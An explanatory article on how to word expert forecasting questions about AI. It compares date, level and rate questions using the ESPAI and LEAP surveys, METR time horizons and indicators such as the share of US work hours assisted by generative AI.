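# Asking Experts How Far and How Fast AI Will Change Things, Instead of When Events Will Happen

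## Three ways to ask about the future of AI

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting experts to state what they believe about an uncertain quantity and how unsure they are. Analysts use it when measurements are scarce and a decision cannot wait for more, as with reactor accidents or volcanic eruptions. It is stricter than an opinion poll because the organizers define the outcome in advance, give every expert the same background figures, and ask for numbers that can be checked later. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, point out that policymakers routinely consult experts when a technology is new and uncertainty is high. They add that when a question is vague, forecasters with opposite views can each claim afterwards to have been more accurate.

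The best-known expert surveys about AI ask for dates. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016, asks researchers with papers at leading AI venues when they expect machines to match human abilities, how quickly they expect the field to advance, and whether they expect the results to be good or bad. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

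### Change without a date

A date suits an event, such as a law taking effect or a model passing a test that no model had passed before. But much of AI's effect on society is gradual. American workplaces, for example, did not all adopt AI at once. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites one survey in which about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, and another in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Forecasters could name the month when the second figure will pass 50%, but nothing in particular would change that month.

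Adoption has depth as well as breadth. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), at least a fifth of workers use AI in each of more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. A question about when AI will be "adopted" therefore needs to specify how many workers must use it, in how many occupations, and for how much of the day.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by RAND researchers, separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. Of the three, capability can most plausibly be given a date. Deployment and transformation spread across firms over years, so planners have to track them as they happen. The report recommends tying any rethinking of plans to observable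 developments, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

### One subject, three questions

This section uses AI help at work as its example. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey American workers every quarter about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. As the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* explains, they combine how often and how long people report using it with the days and hours those people worked. This gives bounds on the share of all work hours in which AI helped. That share is an indicator, meaning a measured series that anyone can look up later. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the share at 4.1% for late 2024 and 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026.

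A date question is about when a stated event will happen or when an indicator will reach a stated threshold, for example the year in which generative AI will first assist 10% of US work hours. If an expert answers 2028, an agency that wants retraining courses in place by then knows how long it has. But the agency does not learn whether the share will be 12% or 40% two years later. The answer also depends on the 10% threshold, which somebody probably chose because it is a round number.

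A level question asks what value something will have on a fixed date. The main source of such questions about AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. Each round puts five or six forecasting questions to computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy experts, as well as to members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. One LEAP question asked what percentage of US work hours would be assisted by generative AI at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030, as estimated by a future edition of the survey described above or a similar study. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%. A ministry drawing up its 2030 budget can use that figure directly, but would have little use for the year in which the share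 passes 10%.

A rate question asks how fast the indicator will change. By what percentage will the share grow each year from 2027 to 2030, or how many years will it take to double? Growth from 4.1% to 6.3% in a little over a year and a half is roughly 30% a year, which would double the share in about two and a half years. A planner can use the rate to estimate how quickly a plan will go out of date. At that pace, an agency that needs three years to train instructors would open to more than twice the demand it had measured at the start.

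A rate is useful only with a starting level, though, and the question has to specify the kind of rate. The share, 6.3% in mid-2026, would reach about 20% at the end of 2030 if it grew by 30% a year, but only 12% or 13% if it kept adding the same number of percentage points each year as it has lately. An expert who says that growth will "continue as before" could mean either.

Another advantage of rates is that people can observe them now and use them to update forecasts of events that have not happened yet. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. The paper's forecasters had expected a smaller speedup. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them,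 had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. The estimate led all of them to forecast that such AI would likely arrive in 2027.

### What the numbers mean

An expert who answers 18% does not think that the share will be exactly 18%. Behind the answer lies a probability distribution, which divides the full 100% of chance among all the values that the indicator might take. Here is a coarse one, for one imaginary expert and the end of 2030:

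| Share of work hours assisted by AI | Chance |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | 25% |
| 9% to 18% | 25% |
| 18% to 28% | 25% |
| Above 28% | 25% |

A quantile is the value that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. This expert's 25% quantile, which many surveys call the 25th percentile, is 9%, and the 75% quantile is 28%. The median is the 50% quantile, here 18%, which the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. The expert gives a 50% chance that the outcome falls between 9% and 28%. Over many such forecasts, about half of the outcomes should fall outside the range, and if none do, the expert's ranges are too wide.

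The three values come from LEAP, for which Murphy and colleagues asked each expert for all three quantiles. The median answers were 9%, 18% and 28%. Because they took each median separately, they warn against reading 9% to 28% as an ordinary confidence interval for the panel. The range also doesn't measure disagreement among the experts, a quarter of whom put their own median at 9% or lower and another quarter at 30% or higher.

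An answer to a date question is also a distribution, over years. With fixed-year wording, the survey supplies a year and the expert gives the probability that the event will have happened by then. With fixed-probability wording, the survey supplies a probability, say 50%, and the expert names the year by which the event is that likely to have happened. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI, treats both as ways of sampling the cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the chance that the event has happened by each year. The two wordings are logically equivalent, although the respondents did not treat them that way. Analysts recover the whole curve by fitting a continuous distribution to each respondent's few pairs of year and probability and then aggregating the fitted curves, as described in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*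 (Adamczewski, 2024).

### From levels to dates and back

Date questions and level questions meet in the fixed-year wording. Compare "What is the chance that the share has reached 10% by the end of 2028?" with "What is the chance that the share is at least 10% at the end of 2028?" If the share never falls, these are the same question, since a share that has once reached 10% stays there or goes higher. Write X(t) for the value of the indicator at time t, and T(x) for the first time it reaches the threshold x. For an indicator that never falls,

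P(T(x) ≤ t) = P(X(t) ≥ x).

When both sides equal one half, t is the expert's median date for reaching x (the left side), and x is the expert's median value at time t (the right side). The median values for successive dates form the expert's median path, which crosses any threshold at the expert's median date for reaching it.

LEAP's median forecasts for the share of work hours assisted by AI were 4% for the end of 2025, 8% for the end of 2027 and 18% for 2030. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* reproduces the first two from the panel's results. The share passes 10% in the second half of 2028, whether it grows linearly or by a steady percentage between the last two points. The same three answers also give dates for 5%, 12% and 15% without separate questions, whereas a date question would have covered only one threshold. The medians also imply growth of about 31% a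 year from 2027 to 2030, but this is only a substitute for asking about growth directly, because an expert's median growth rate need not equal the growth between two medians.

The other quantiles also carry over, but in reverse, so a low quantile for the level becomes a high quantile for the date. If the 25% quantile for the share at the end of 2030 is 9%, there is a 75% chance that the share is at least 9% by then, so the end of 2030 is the 75% quantile for the date when the share reaches 9%.

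The link also provides a way to check consistency, and it holds for a group's medians as long as the same people answer both questions and each person's answers are consistent. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked both kinds of question about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI model completes with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results. The median expert predicted that the longest horizon any model would achieve by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that a model would manage tasks of eight hours or more in 2030 or earlier.

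A record cannot fall, so these answers should lie on one path. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, but going from 3.4 to eight hours by some point in 2030 means doubling only about every two and a half to three years. The experts may have expected progress to slow that sharply, though that would be odd, since METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. It seems at least as likely that people reason differently when asked for a year than when asked for a number of hours.

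Asking for a date raises a problem that asking for a level does not, because the event may never happen. An expert whose median path flattens out at 15% has no median date for reaching 20%. LEAP dealt with this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined, roughly, as affordable AI that outperforms a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, then asked in what year they would agree, if they ever did. The median answers were 80% and 2050. Together, these give only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so the even-odds date is some years after 2050.

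### When the indicator can fall

The share of work hours is not a record. Workers can drop a tool, employers can ban one, and a survey can draw an unusual sample. "Has reached 10% by 2028" then covers more cases than "is at least 10% in 2028", because it includes those in which the share touched 10% and slipped back. The equation becomes an inequality:

P(T(x) ≤ t) ≥ P(X(t) ≥ x).

An expert might see a 50% chance that the share will be at least 18% at the end of 2030, and a further 10% chance that it will have reached 18% earlier but fallen back below it. The median path then crosses 18% at the end of 2030. But the chance that the share will have reached 18% by then is 60%, so the median date for first reaching 18% is earlier. The median date for first reaching a level can be earlier than the date when the median path crosses it, but never later.

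Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* gives the share of work hours assisted by generative AI in life, physical and social science occupations. The share was 6.1% at the end of 2025, rose to 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026, and fell to 10.1% in the second. By mid-2026 it had reached 12% but was no longer that high. Much of a swing that size within one group of occupations is probably sampling noise. Noise makes first-crossing dates earlier, because a single high reading is enough to settle the question.

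National figures also fluctuate, though less. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, put the share of work hours that AI saves at 1.81% in the second quarter of 2025, 1.75% in the third and 2.00% in the fourth. So the date for 1.8% is the second quarter if reaching it once is enough, and the fourth if the share has to stay at or above that level.

Careful wording deals with most of this. LEAP's question on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, asks for the highest accuracy that any model has achieved by each date. That record can't fall, so asking how high it will be by a given date is again equivalent to asking when it will reach a given level. For a series that can fall, a date question might count a threshold as reached only after four quarters in a row at or above it. The answer still wouldn't reflect later declines, so a planner who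 needs to know how things will stand in 2030 should ask for the level in 2030.

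## How much the wording changes the answer

Question wording may explain why the LEAP experts' two answers about METR's time horizon are hard to reconcile. AI Impacts has tested a similar effect in ESPAI since 2016 by randomly assigning half its respondents one question and the other half a logically equivalent one.

### Fixing the year or the probability

Every ESPAI question about how soon AI will reach a milestone comes in two versions. One milestone is high-level machine intelligence, the survey's term for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the respondents to this question gave the number of years until the chance of such AI existing would be 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed-probability wording). The other half gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed-year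 wording).

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, count 875 answers under fixed-probability wording and 837 under fixed-year wording. Each person saw only one wording throughout the survey, so nobody could compare the two versions and reconcile them. With groups this large and a random split, a big difference between the halves almost certainly comes from the wording. Adamczewski gives the median answers before any curve-fitting, both for all tasks and for a second milestone, the automation of all occupations:

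| Milestone | Fixed-probability wording: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed-year wording: chance within the stated time |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| All occupations | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

For all tasks, people asked to name a year (fixed-probability wording) put a 50% chance 20 years away. People asked for the chance at 20 years (fixed-year wording) gave 30%, and their median did not reach 50% until 40 years. The fitted and averaged curves also differ by a factor of two, reaching 50% after 17 years under fixed-probability wording and 34 under fixed-year wording.

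That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift that drew attention to the 2023 survey, in which the combined date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047. The 2022 and 2023 surveys each used both wordings, so the wording did not cause that shift. When Grace and colleagues compared only the fixed-probability answers, the dates had still moved significantly earlier. But comparing a fixed-year survey from 2022 with a fixed-probability survey from 2023 would have greatly overstated how far opinion had shifted.

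The wording affected answers across the whole range of opinion. The most optimistic 15% of respondents expected a 50% chance for all tasks within 7 years under fixed-probability wording, and within 10 years under fixed-year wording. The most sceptical 15% thought the chance would take at least 20 years to reach 10% under fixed-probability wording, and at least 40 years under fixed-year wording.

The wording also affects answers about single jobs. When respondents were asked how likely it was that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, their median answer was 50%. When others were asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of them chose 2043 or earlier. A forecast of a 50% chance by 2043 was therefore typical in the first group but cautious in the second.

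For all occupations, the two wordings are closer where they can be compared. The median respondent put a 10% chance at 40 years under fixed-probability wording and at 50 years under fixed-year wording. The fixed-year version stopped at 50 years, so its medians don't include a date for a 50% chance.

Fixed-year wording produced later dates in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, showed the same pattern around the time of the 2016 survey, so the cause is probably not specific to AI researchers. The 2024 edition's title includes "sooner than we thought", which suggests that dates moved earlier again. But AI Impacts' summary doesn't separate the answers by wording, so it doesn't show whether wording still affected the dates.

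### All tasks and all occupations

The change from "all tasks" to "all occupations" moves the answers even further. ESPAI describes full automation of labor as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks.

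In every edition that Grace and colleagues compare, it is more than sixty years later:

| Edition | Answers on all tasks | Even odds | Answers on all occupations | Even odds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2061 | 97 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 461 | 2060 | 202 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | 774 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates combine the two wordings, each of which went to about half of the respondents. The 2016 counts include all responses, while the later ones leave out invalid answers. The size of the gap in 2016 and 2022 is uncertain because there were only 97 and 202 answers on occupations in those years, but its direction never changes.

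The occupation dates moved earlier between 2016 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives 2016 medians of 50, 100 and 200 years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation. The 2023 medians under the same wording were 40, 70 and 100 years. The all-tasks date, which is earlier than the occupation date, has had far more publicity, according to Adamczewski, so many readers know only the all-tasks date.

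The two questions differ in what came before them as well as in wording. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, most often one in computing and mathematics or in the sciences. People who received the tasks question weren't asked any such questions first. Thinking about the hardest case may have led the occupations group to give a later date for the whole set.

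Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who expected wars or bans could have taken them into account for occupations but not for tasks. This difference alone seems unlikely to explain the gap, since the median respondent would have to expect enough disruption to lengthen a forecast from 20 years to 70.

In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues draw on their experience of testing the questions to suggest that people may also have read them differently. Some may have assumed that occupations include physical work but that tasks are mostly mental. Others may have pictured employers actually replacing their staff, even though they were told to consider only feasibility.

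The spread of answers is consistent with respondents having read the occupations question in different ways. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski finds one large cluster of respondents who put the chance of automating all occupations near zero and another who put it near 100%. Answers about automating all tasks never split as sharply. If the split reflected a real disagreement about AI, one would expect to see it for tasks as well.

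An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. AI Impacts could ask some respondents about all occupations without the warm-up, ask others about all tasks after it, and give every group the same instruction about disruption. If the dates changed with the warm-up but not with the definition, the order of the questions would explain the difference.

ESPAI also offers a third way to estimate when AI will reach human level, based on the pace of progress. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their research area had covered since they joined it. Grace and colleagues projected each area forward at a constant pace, and the median area reached human level in 19 years. That is close to the combined survey's 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 years for all occupations. The comparison is rough, because half of the areas reaching human level is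 a much weaker condition than machines doing everything.

Wording also affects the answers to some questions about risk, though less. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A different group considered only cases in which this happened because people could not control AI systems. Its median was 10%, although the narrower event cannot be more probable. The means were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%, and medians easily move between round numbers such as 5% and 10%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* treats these and two related questions as giving similar answers, which is fair in comparison with a gap of sixty years.

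### Why a fixed year gives later dates

Nobody has established why fixed-year wording produces later dates. One possibility is that people start from zero and don't move far enough. When asked for a year, they start from today and work forward, so stopping too soon gives an early date. When asked for a probability, they start from no chance and work upward, so stopping too soon gives a low probability, which implies a late date. This would produce a difference in the direction that ESPAI found.

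Respondents may also take the years listed in the question, such as 10, 20 and 40, as a hint about the range the organizers consider sensible. AI Impacts could check this by asking some people about 5, 10 and 20 years and others about 20, 50 and 100. Both groups would judge the chance within 20 years, and if their answers differed, the list of years would be part of the cause.

Fixed-probability wording also encourages people to assume that the event will happen. A doubter asked for the chance of the event by each of three given years can easily enter 0% each time. If the form instead asks for the year with a 90% chance, the doubter has to write "never" in a box meant for a number. Some people did, and Grace and colleagues recorded the answer as 100 million years. If one respondent in a hundred does this, the mean is at least a million years, which is about the mean in Adamczewski's figures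 for a 90% chance of automating all occupations. Others may have had similar doubts and entered a large but ordinary number. But doubters cannot account for the whole effect, because the optimists' dates changed too.

Some respondents may misunderstand the fixed-year form. Its three probabilities should be cumulative, so the chance within 20 years includes the chance within 10. Suppose someone thinks the event has a 10% chance of happening in the first 10 years, 20% in the next 10 and 30% in the 20 after that. The correct entries are 10%, 30% and 60%, but someone who misreads the form would enter 10%, 20% and 30%, and the fitted date would be too late.

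Grace and colleagues removed answers from 196 participants because the probabilities fell over time. Seven of those participants had also given fixed-year probabilities that added up to 100%, as though they were dividing one event among the dates. Removing falling answers would not exclude the person in the example, whose numbers rise, so it is unknown how many participants misread the question this way.

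Overprecision, or stating ranges that are too narrow, does not explain the difference. The fixed-probability answers are closer together, since the median respondent put 15 years between a 10% chance and a 50% chance of automating all tasks, compared with 30 years under fixed-year wording. But if people had only narrowed their ranges around the same median, the 10% date would have been later under fixed-probability wording, and it was earlier, at 5 years instead of 10.

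### Level questions involve the same choice

The organizers of a level question can also fix the probability and ask for the value, or fix the value and ask for the probability. For example, they can ask what share of US work hours generative AI has an even chance of exceeding at the end of 2030, or they can ask for the chance that the share will be at least 18%. An expert whose median is 18% should answer 50% to the second question. LEAP fixes the probabilities by asking for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles.

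ESPAI's finding that fixed-probability wording gives earlier dates doesn't show whether it would also give higher levels, because respondents were thinking about dates. The effect could even reverse if people start from the present and adjust too little. They would name dates that are too early, which makes AI progress look fast, but for a growing indicator they would name levels too close to today's, which makes progress look slow.

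In a laboratory study, *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) had participants compare an uncertain quantity with a probability wheel, a disc whose colored sector shows the odds. One method fixed the odds and varied the value, while the other fixed the value and varied the odds. Fixing the value worked slightly but consistently better. Participants contradicted themselves less often and gave more accurate quantiles, and most of them preferred it.

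This is some evidence for fixing the value, but the advantage was small and the procedure was quite different from ESPAI's. In ESPAI, the AI researchers typed numbers into boxes, made no comparisons with a wheel, and never saw the curves that analysts later fitted to their answers. Any of these differences could matter as much as which number is fixed.

Fixing the value also requires the organizers to choose good values in advance, which is difficult when an indicator is changing quickly. If they offer 5%, 10% and 15% for the share of work hours in 2030, an expert who expects 40% and one who expects 70% will both give a probability near 100% that the share will exceed each value, so their answers will look the same. Fixing the probability avoids this problem because experts can name any value.

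### Which wording is more accurate

AI Impacts does not know which wording gives more reliable dates, so Grace and colleagues gave both equal weight. Their date of 2047 for all tasks is a compromise between two groups that gave quite different answers. A reader with reason to trust one wording more could reasonably shift the date by several years.

Recent events offer a weak argument for fixed-probability wording. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all expected too little. If people tend to predict dates that are too late, wording that produces earlier dates will look better even if it adds no insight. In a period of disappointing progress, fixed-year wording would look better for the same reason.

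Analysts can now directly test which wording produced more accurate forecasts. ESPAI usually asks about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the ten-year mark for the 2016 edition fell in 2026. An analyst could decide which of that edition's tasks AI can now do and compare the outcomes with the probabilities from each wording. For fixed-probability answers, the analyst would have to read the ten-year probability off a fitted curve.

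The test would need to include tasks that AI still cannot do. A sample of only milestones already reached would favor whichever wording gave the earlier dates. Judges would also have to settle awkward cases, because ESPAI counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to, even if no lab has tried.

Survey organizers can keep their wording the same from one round to the next so that a change of wording isn't mistaken for a change of opinion. The dates could still be wrong. When there are enough respondents, organizers can also randomly assign half to each of two wordings and publish the two results separately before combining them.

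### One benchmark, two questions

LEAP's pair of questions about METR's time horizon was not an experiment of this kind, because one concerned the level at the end of 2026 and the other the date for eight hours, which are different points on the curve. Comparing the answers requires an assumption about growth, and the simplest is that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace. The doubling time is then

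doubling time = time elapsed × ln 2 / ln(final value / starting value).

For the rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours that the median expert forecast, over about 8.4 months, this gives one doubling every 7.1 months. At the same pace, the horizon would need a little under nine more months to go from 3.4 to eight hours, and would get there in September 2027. The same calculation works for the other groups, using the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute:

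| Group | Median horizon, end of 2026 | Eight hours at the same pace | Median date given for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | 2037 |

The groups almost agree about the end of 2026, but their dates for reaching eight hours are up to nine years apart. A forecast for the next eight months leaves little room for disagreement, especially when everyone starts from the same recent figure. The date question left people to decide how long the trend would last, so their general expectations about AI probably influenced their answers more.

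The experts' answers are consistent with each other. A median of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and a median date of 2030 for eight hours are two points on a rising path, and the rules of probability don't determine how fast the path must rise between them. An expert could expect a slow rise if they believe that the easiest improvements are nearly exhausted, or that computing power will become harder to buy.

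At least some of the experts must have expected growth to slow, or reasoned differently about the date than about the level, because disagreement among them does not explain the slower pace. If each had expected steady growth at their own rate, the expert with the middle rate would have given both the median level and the median date, and the two medians would lie on one steady curve.

The record also moves in jumps, because METR adds models one at a time. The result of 3 hours and 6 minutes that it published during the survey came from one model, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. An expert who had expected a strong new model to be scored soon could have forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year without believing in a seven-month doubling time, because most of the rise would come from one jump and growth could be slow afterwards. This makes 2030 easier to reconcile with 3.4 hours, but it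 doesn't explain why growth after the jump should be so slow.

Asking the same experts how long the longest horizon will be at the end of 2030 would help to tell a real expectation of slowdown from an effect of the wording. They have already answered the date version of this question. Because a record cannot fall, if their median date for reaching eight hours is 2030, their median level should be below eight hours at the end of 2029 and at least eight a year later. Steady doubling every 7.1 months would instead give about 370 hours by the end of 2030. If the experts answered nine or ten hours, that would show they expect a slowdown. An answer of 100 hours would almost certainly contradict their own date, because the horizon would have to grow more than tenfold in a single year.

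## Choosing the question type and the indicator

Since different questions draw such different answers, organizers should begin with the decision that the forecast is for and pick the question to suit it. Electricity is a useful example, because different decisions about it call for different questions. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, against a baseline of about 1%. An organizer could work through these steps:

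1. Write down the decision, who will make it and by when.
2. If something in particular happens at one value of the indicator, ask when the indicator will reach that value. A grid operator whose lines will overload at a known demand needs a date.
3. If the consequences simply grow with the amount, ask for the level in the year that the decision covers. A utility choosing how much generating capacity to have ready in 2030 needs the level in 2030.
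4. If the decision is about how often to revise a plan, or how long it can wait, ask for the rate and give the starting level. A regulator choosing between yearly and five-yearly reviews needs to know how fast demand is growing.

Round numbers can look like real thresholds. One check is to move the number slightly. If the grid operator would do the same thing at 9% or 11% as at 10%, then 10% is not a real threshold, and a level question will work better.

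### When to ask for a date

Some thresholds change what people have to do. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework rated dangerous capabilities on four levels of risk. A model could reach "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats by giving anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create such a threat. Crossing that threshold would greatly enlarge the group that poses the danger, which is otherwise mostly a few specialists. A health agency that needs two years to prepare would get little help from a forecast of the average score on a biology test in 2027, because it needs to know whether the threshold is at least two years away.

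If the decision has a deadline, organizers can ask how likely the threshold is to be reached by then. The AI Digest did this in its yearly forecasting survey for 2025. According to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for these threats to "high" by the end of the year, which it did.

Outside such cases, level questions are usually better. They suit yearly budgets, and their answers can be checked on a known date. LEAP asked experts to forecast some levels for the end of 2025, only months ahead, so its organizers could soon start checking who was accurate. If an expert says that an event will happen in 2050 and it has not happened by 2035, nobody can yet tell whether the expert was right. However, a level question needs a good indicator, while a date question needs only a well-defined event.

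### Five tests for an indicator

A good indicator has a named source, a definition that will stay the same until the last forecast date, and a publisher likely to keep reporting it until then. It should also be far enough below its maximum to show further change, and be relevant to what the forecast's users care about. An indicator can easily fail these tests. For example, the AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so the question had no answer.

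Benchmark scores usually have a clear source but little room to rise. LEAP's FrontierMath question named Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, as its source and covered only the three tiers of problems that existed in April 2025. Murphy and colleagues also planned for cases where the score might become unavailable or unreliable. If Epoch AI changed the older problems, the organizers would pay for a test on the original set. If it stopped reporting because models had passed 90%, at least three outside experts would help settle the answer. If models had seen the problems in training, the organizers could adjust or discard the score.

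The best model scored 19% when LEAP asked the question, and the median expert forecast 75% for 2030. According to Todd, models had reached 94% by September 2026. The 2030 score can therefore no longer distinguish moderate progress from enormous progress.

Respondents also need to know the indicator's highest possible value. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the maximum average score is about 1.82, yet Epoch AI found some forecasts above that. Even a high score would not show that AI can automate research, because the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real projects can involve millions of lines of code.

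The share of work hours assisted by AI does better on most tests. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) uses a quarterly survey that began in August 2024. The definition is explicit but rough. Workers choose a bracket, such as one to four hours a day, and Bick and colleagues publish the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals the brackets allow.

If the series ends, LEAP will accept a similar study only if it is also a survey. That condition matters because records of chatbot conversations measure something different. Bick and colleagues warn in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that measures based on these records tend to classify chats under generic activities that span many occupations.

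The share of work hours in which people use AI was 6.3% in mid-2026, so it has plenty of room to rise. Its main weakness is that it leaves out work AI does alone. If a company replaces an employee who used AI with a system that works alone, the number of assisted hours falls even though AI is doing more of the work.

Daily use of AI companions is relevant to concerns about loneliness and dependence, but it is loosely defined. LEAP took its baseline from a July 2025 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 6% of US adults said they used AI for companionship at least once a day. Respondents decided for themselves what companionship meant. LEAP will also accept polls whose questions mention emotional support and social interaction as well as companionship. Someone who asks a chatbot for comfort after a quarrel might answer no to the original question and yes to a broader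 one, so the share could rise without any change in behavior. If no suitable poll appears in the year before a forecast date, the Forecasting Research Institute will survey at least 1,000 adults itself.

Labor's share of income has a much longer record. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts it at around 60% of US GDP for over a century. A large fall would therefore stand out, and the share could fall a long way before reaching zero, the limit that matters here. The question has to specify one data series, though, because statisticians differ on how much of a self-employed person's income to count as pay for work.

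Labor's share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. LEAP's question on white-collar jobs had a similar problem. The median expert expected 2% growth from January 2025 to December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued, but Murphy and colleagues point out that they did not ask how much of this was due to AI.

A series can also cover much less than its name suggests. LEAP asked experts to forecast the figure Our World in Data would report for global private investment in AI, and the median forecast for 2030 was $260 billion, twice the 2024 figure. But the series includes only certain kinds of private equity deals. As Murphy and colleagues note, it may miss spending by publicly traded companies, firms' internal research, government funding, data centers and chip manufacturing. If Google pays for a data center out of its profits, the series may not change. Experts can still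 forecast such a series well, and LEAP warned them that its figures were probably too low. But a forecast that the series will double is weak evidence of how fast total spending on AI will grow.

### Starting from the wrong baseline

Respondents often start from the current value that the organizers give them, so an error in that value can affect the forecasts. LEAP's question on work hours gave a baseline of 2.0% and described it as the average of the range in the St. Louis Fed study. But the question's background text gave that range as 1.3% to 5.4%, whose midpoint is 3.35%. The 2.0% came from an earlier version of the study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint of that range, 4.1%.

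The median forecast of 18% for 2030 is nine times the 2% baseline that respondents saw, but little more than four times the revised baseline of 4.1%. Experts who expected ninefold growth might have answered 37% if they had seen the revised figure, while those who thought directly about 2030 would still have answered 18%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 4%, which is double the baseline respondents saw but no higher than the revised estimate for late 2024. This suggests that many experts did start from the baseline they were shown.

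The AI Digest survey also gave respondents outdated baselines. It listed the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and for someone who expected it to triple, the old figure lowered the forecast by about $5 billion, though underestimating growth caused larger errors. The organizers also updated some reference scores several weeks after the survey opened. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, some respondents reasoned from 55% when the best score was already about 72%.

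Some errors are slips. LEAP's table of blue-collar jobs gave a total of 4,530,000 for May 2024, the same as in its white-collar table, when the correct total was 4,178,000. The growth rate printed below it, 2.67%, was right, but calculating growth from the totals in the blue-collar table would have given 11%.

Organizers can avoid most of these problems by calculating the baseline with the rule that will settle the question and printing the date and version of the source. A second person should recompute every figure. If the source changes while the survey is open, they can show the new figure to later respondents and analyze the two groups separately. Reports should give the baseline that respondents saw.

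### Questions that a later panel will settle

When no suitable data exist, organizers can use opinion instead. If nobody publishes an acceptable figure for work hours, for example, LEAP panelists will give their best estimate of the true value on the resolution date. Other LEAP questions are about opinion from the start, such as what percentage of panelists will agree in January 2031 that hallucination, AI's tendency to make things up, is still a serious limitation.

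Questions like these let organizers reward accuracy on subjects that official statistics don't cover. But the answers depend on who is on the panel. Economists made up about 10% of the panel when LEAP asked its first question of this kind and 20% when it asked the one about hallucination.

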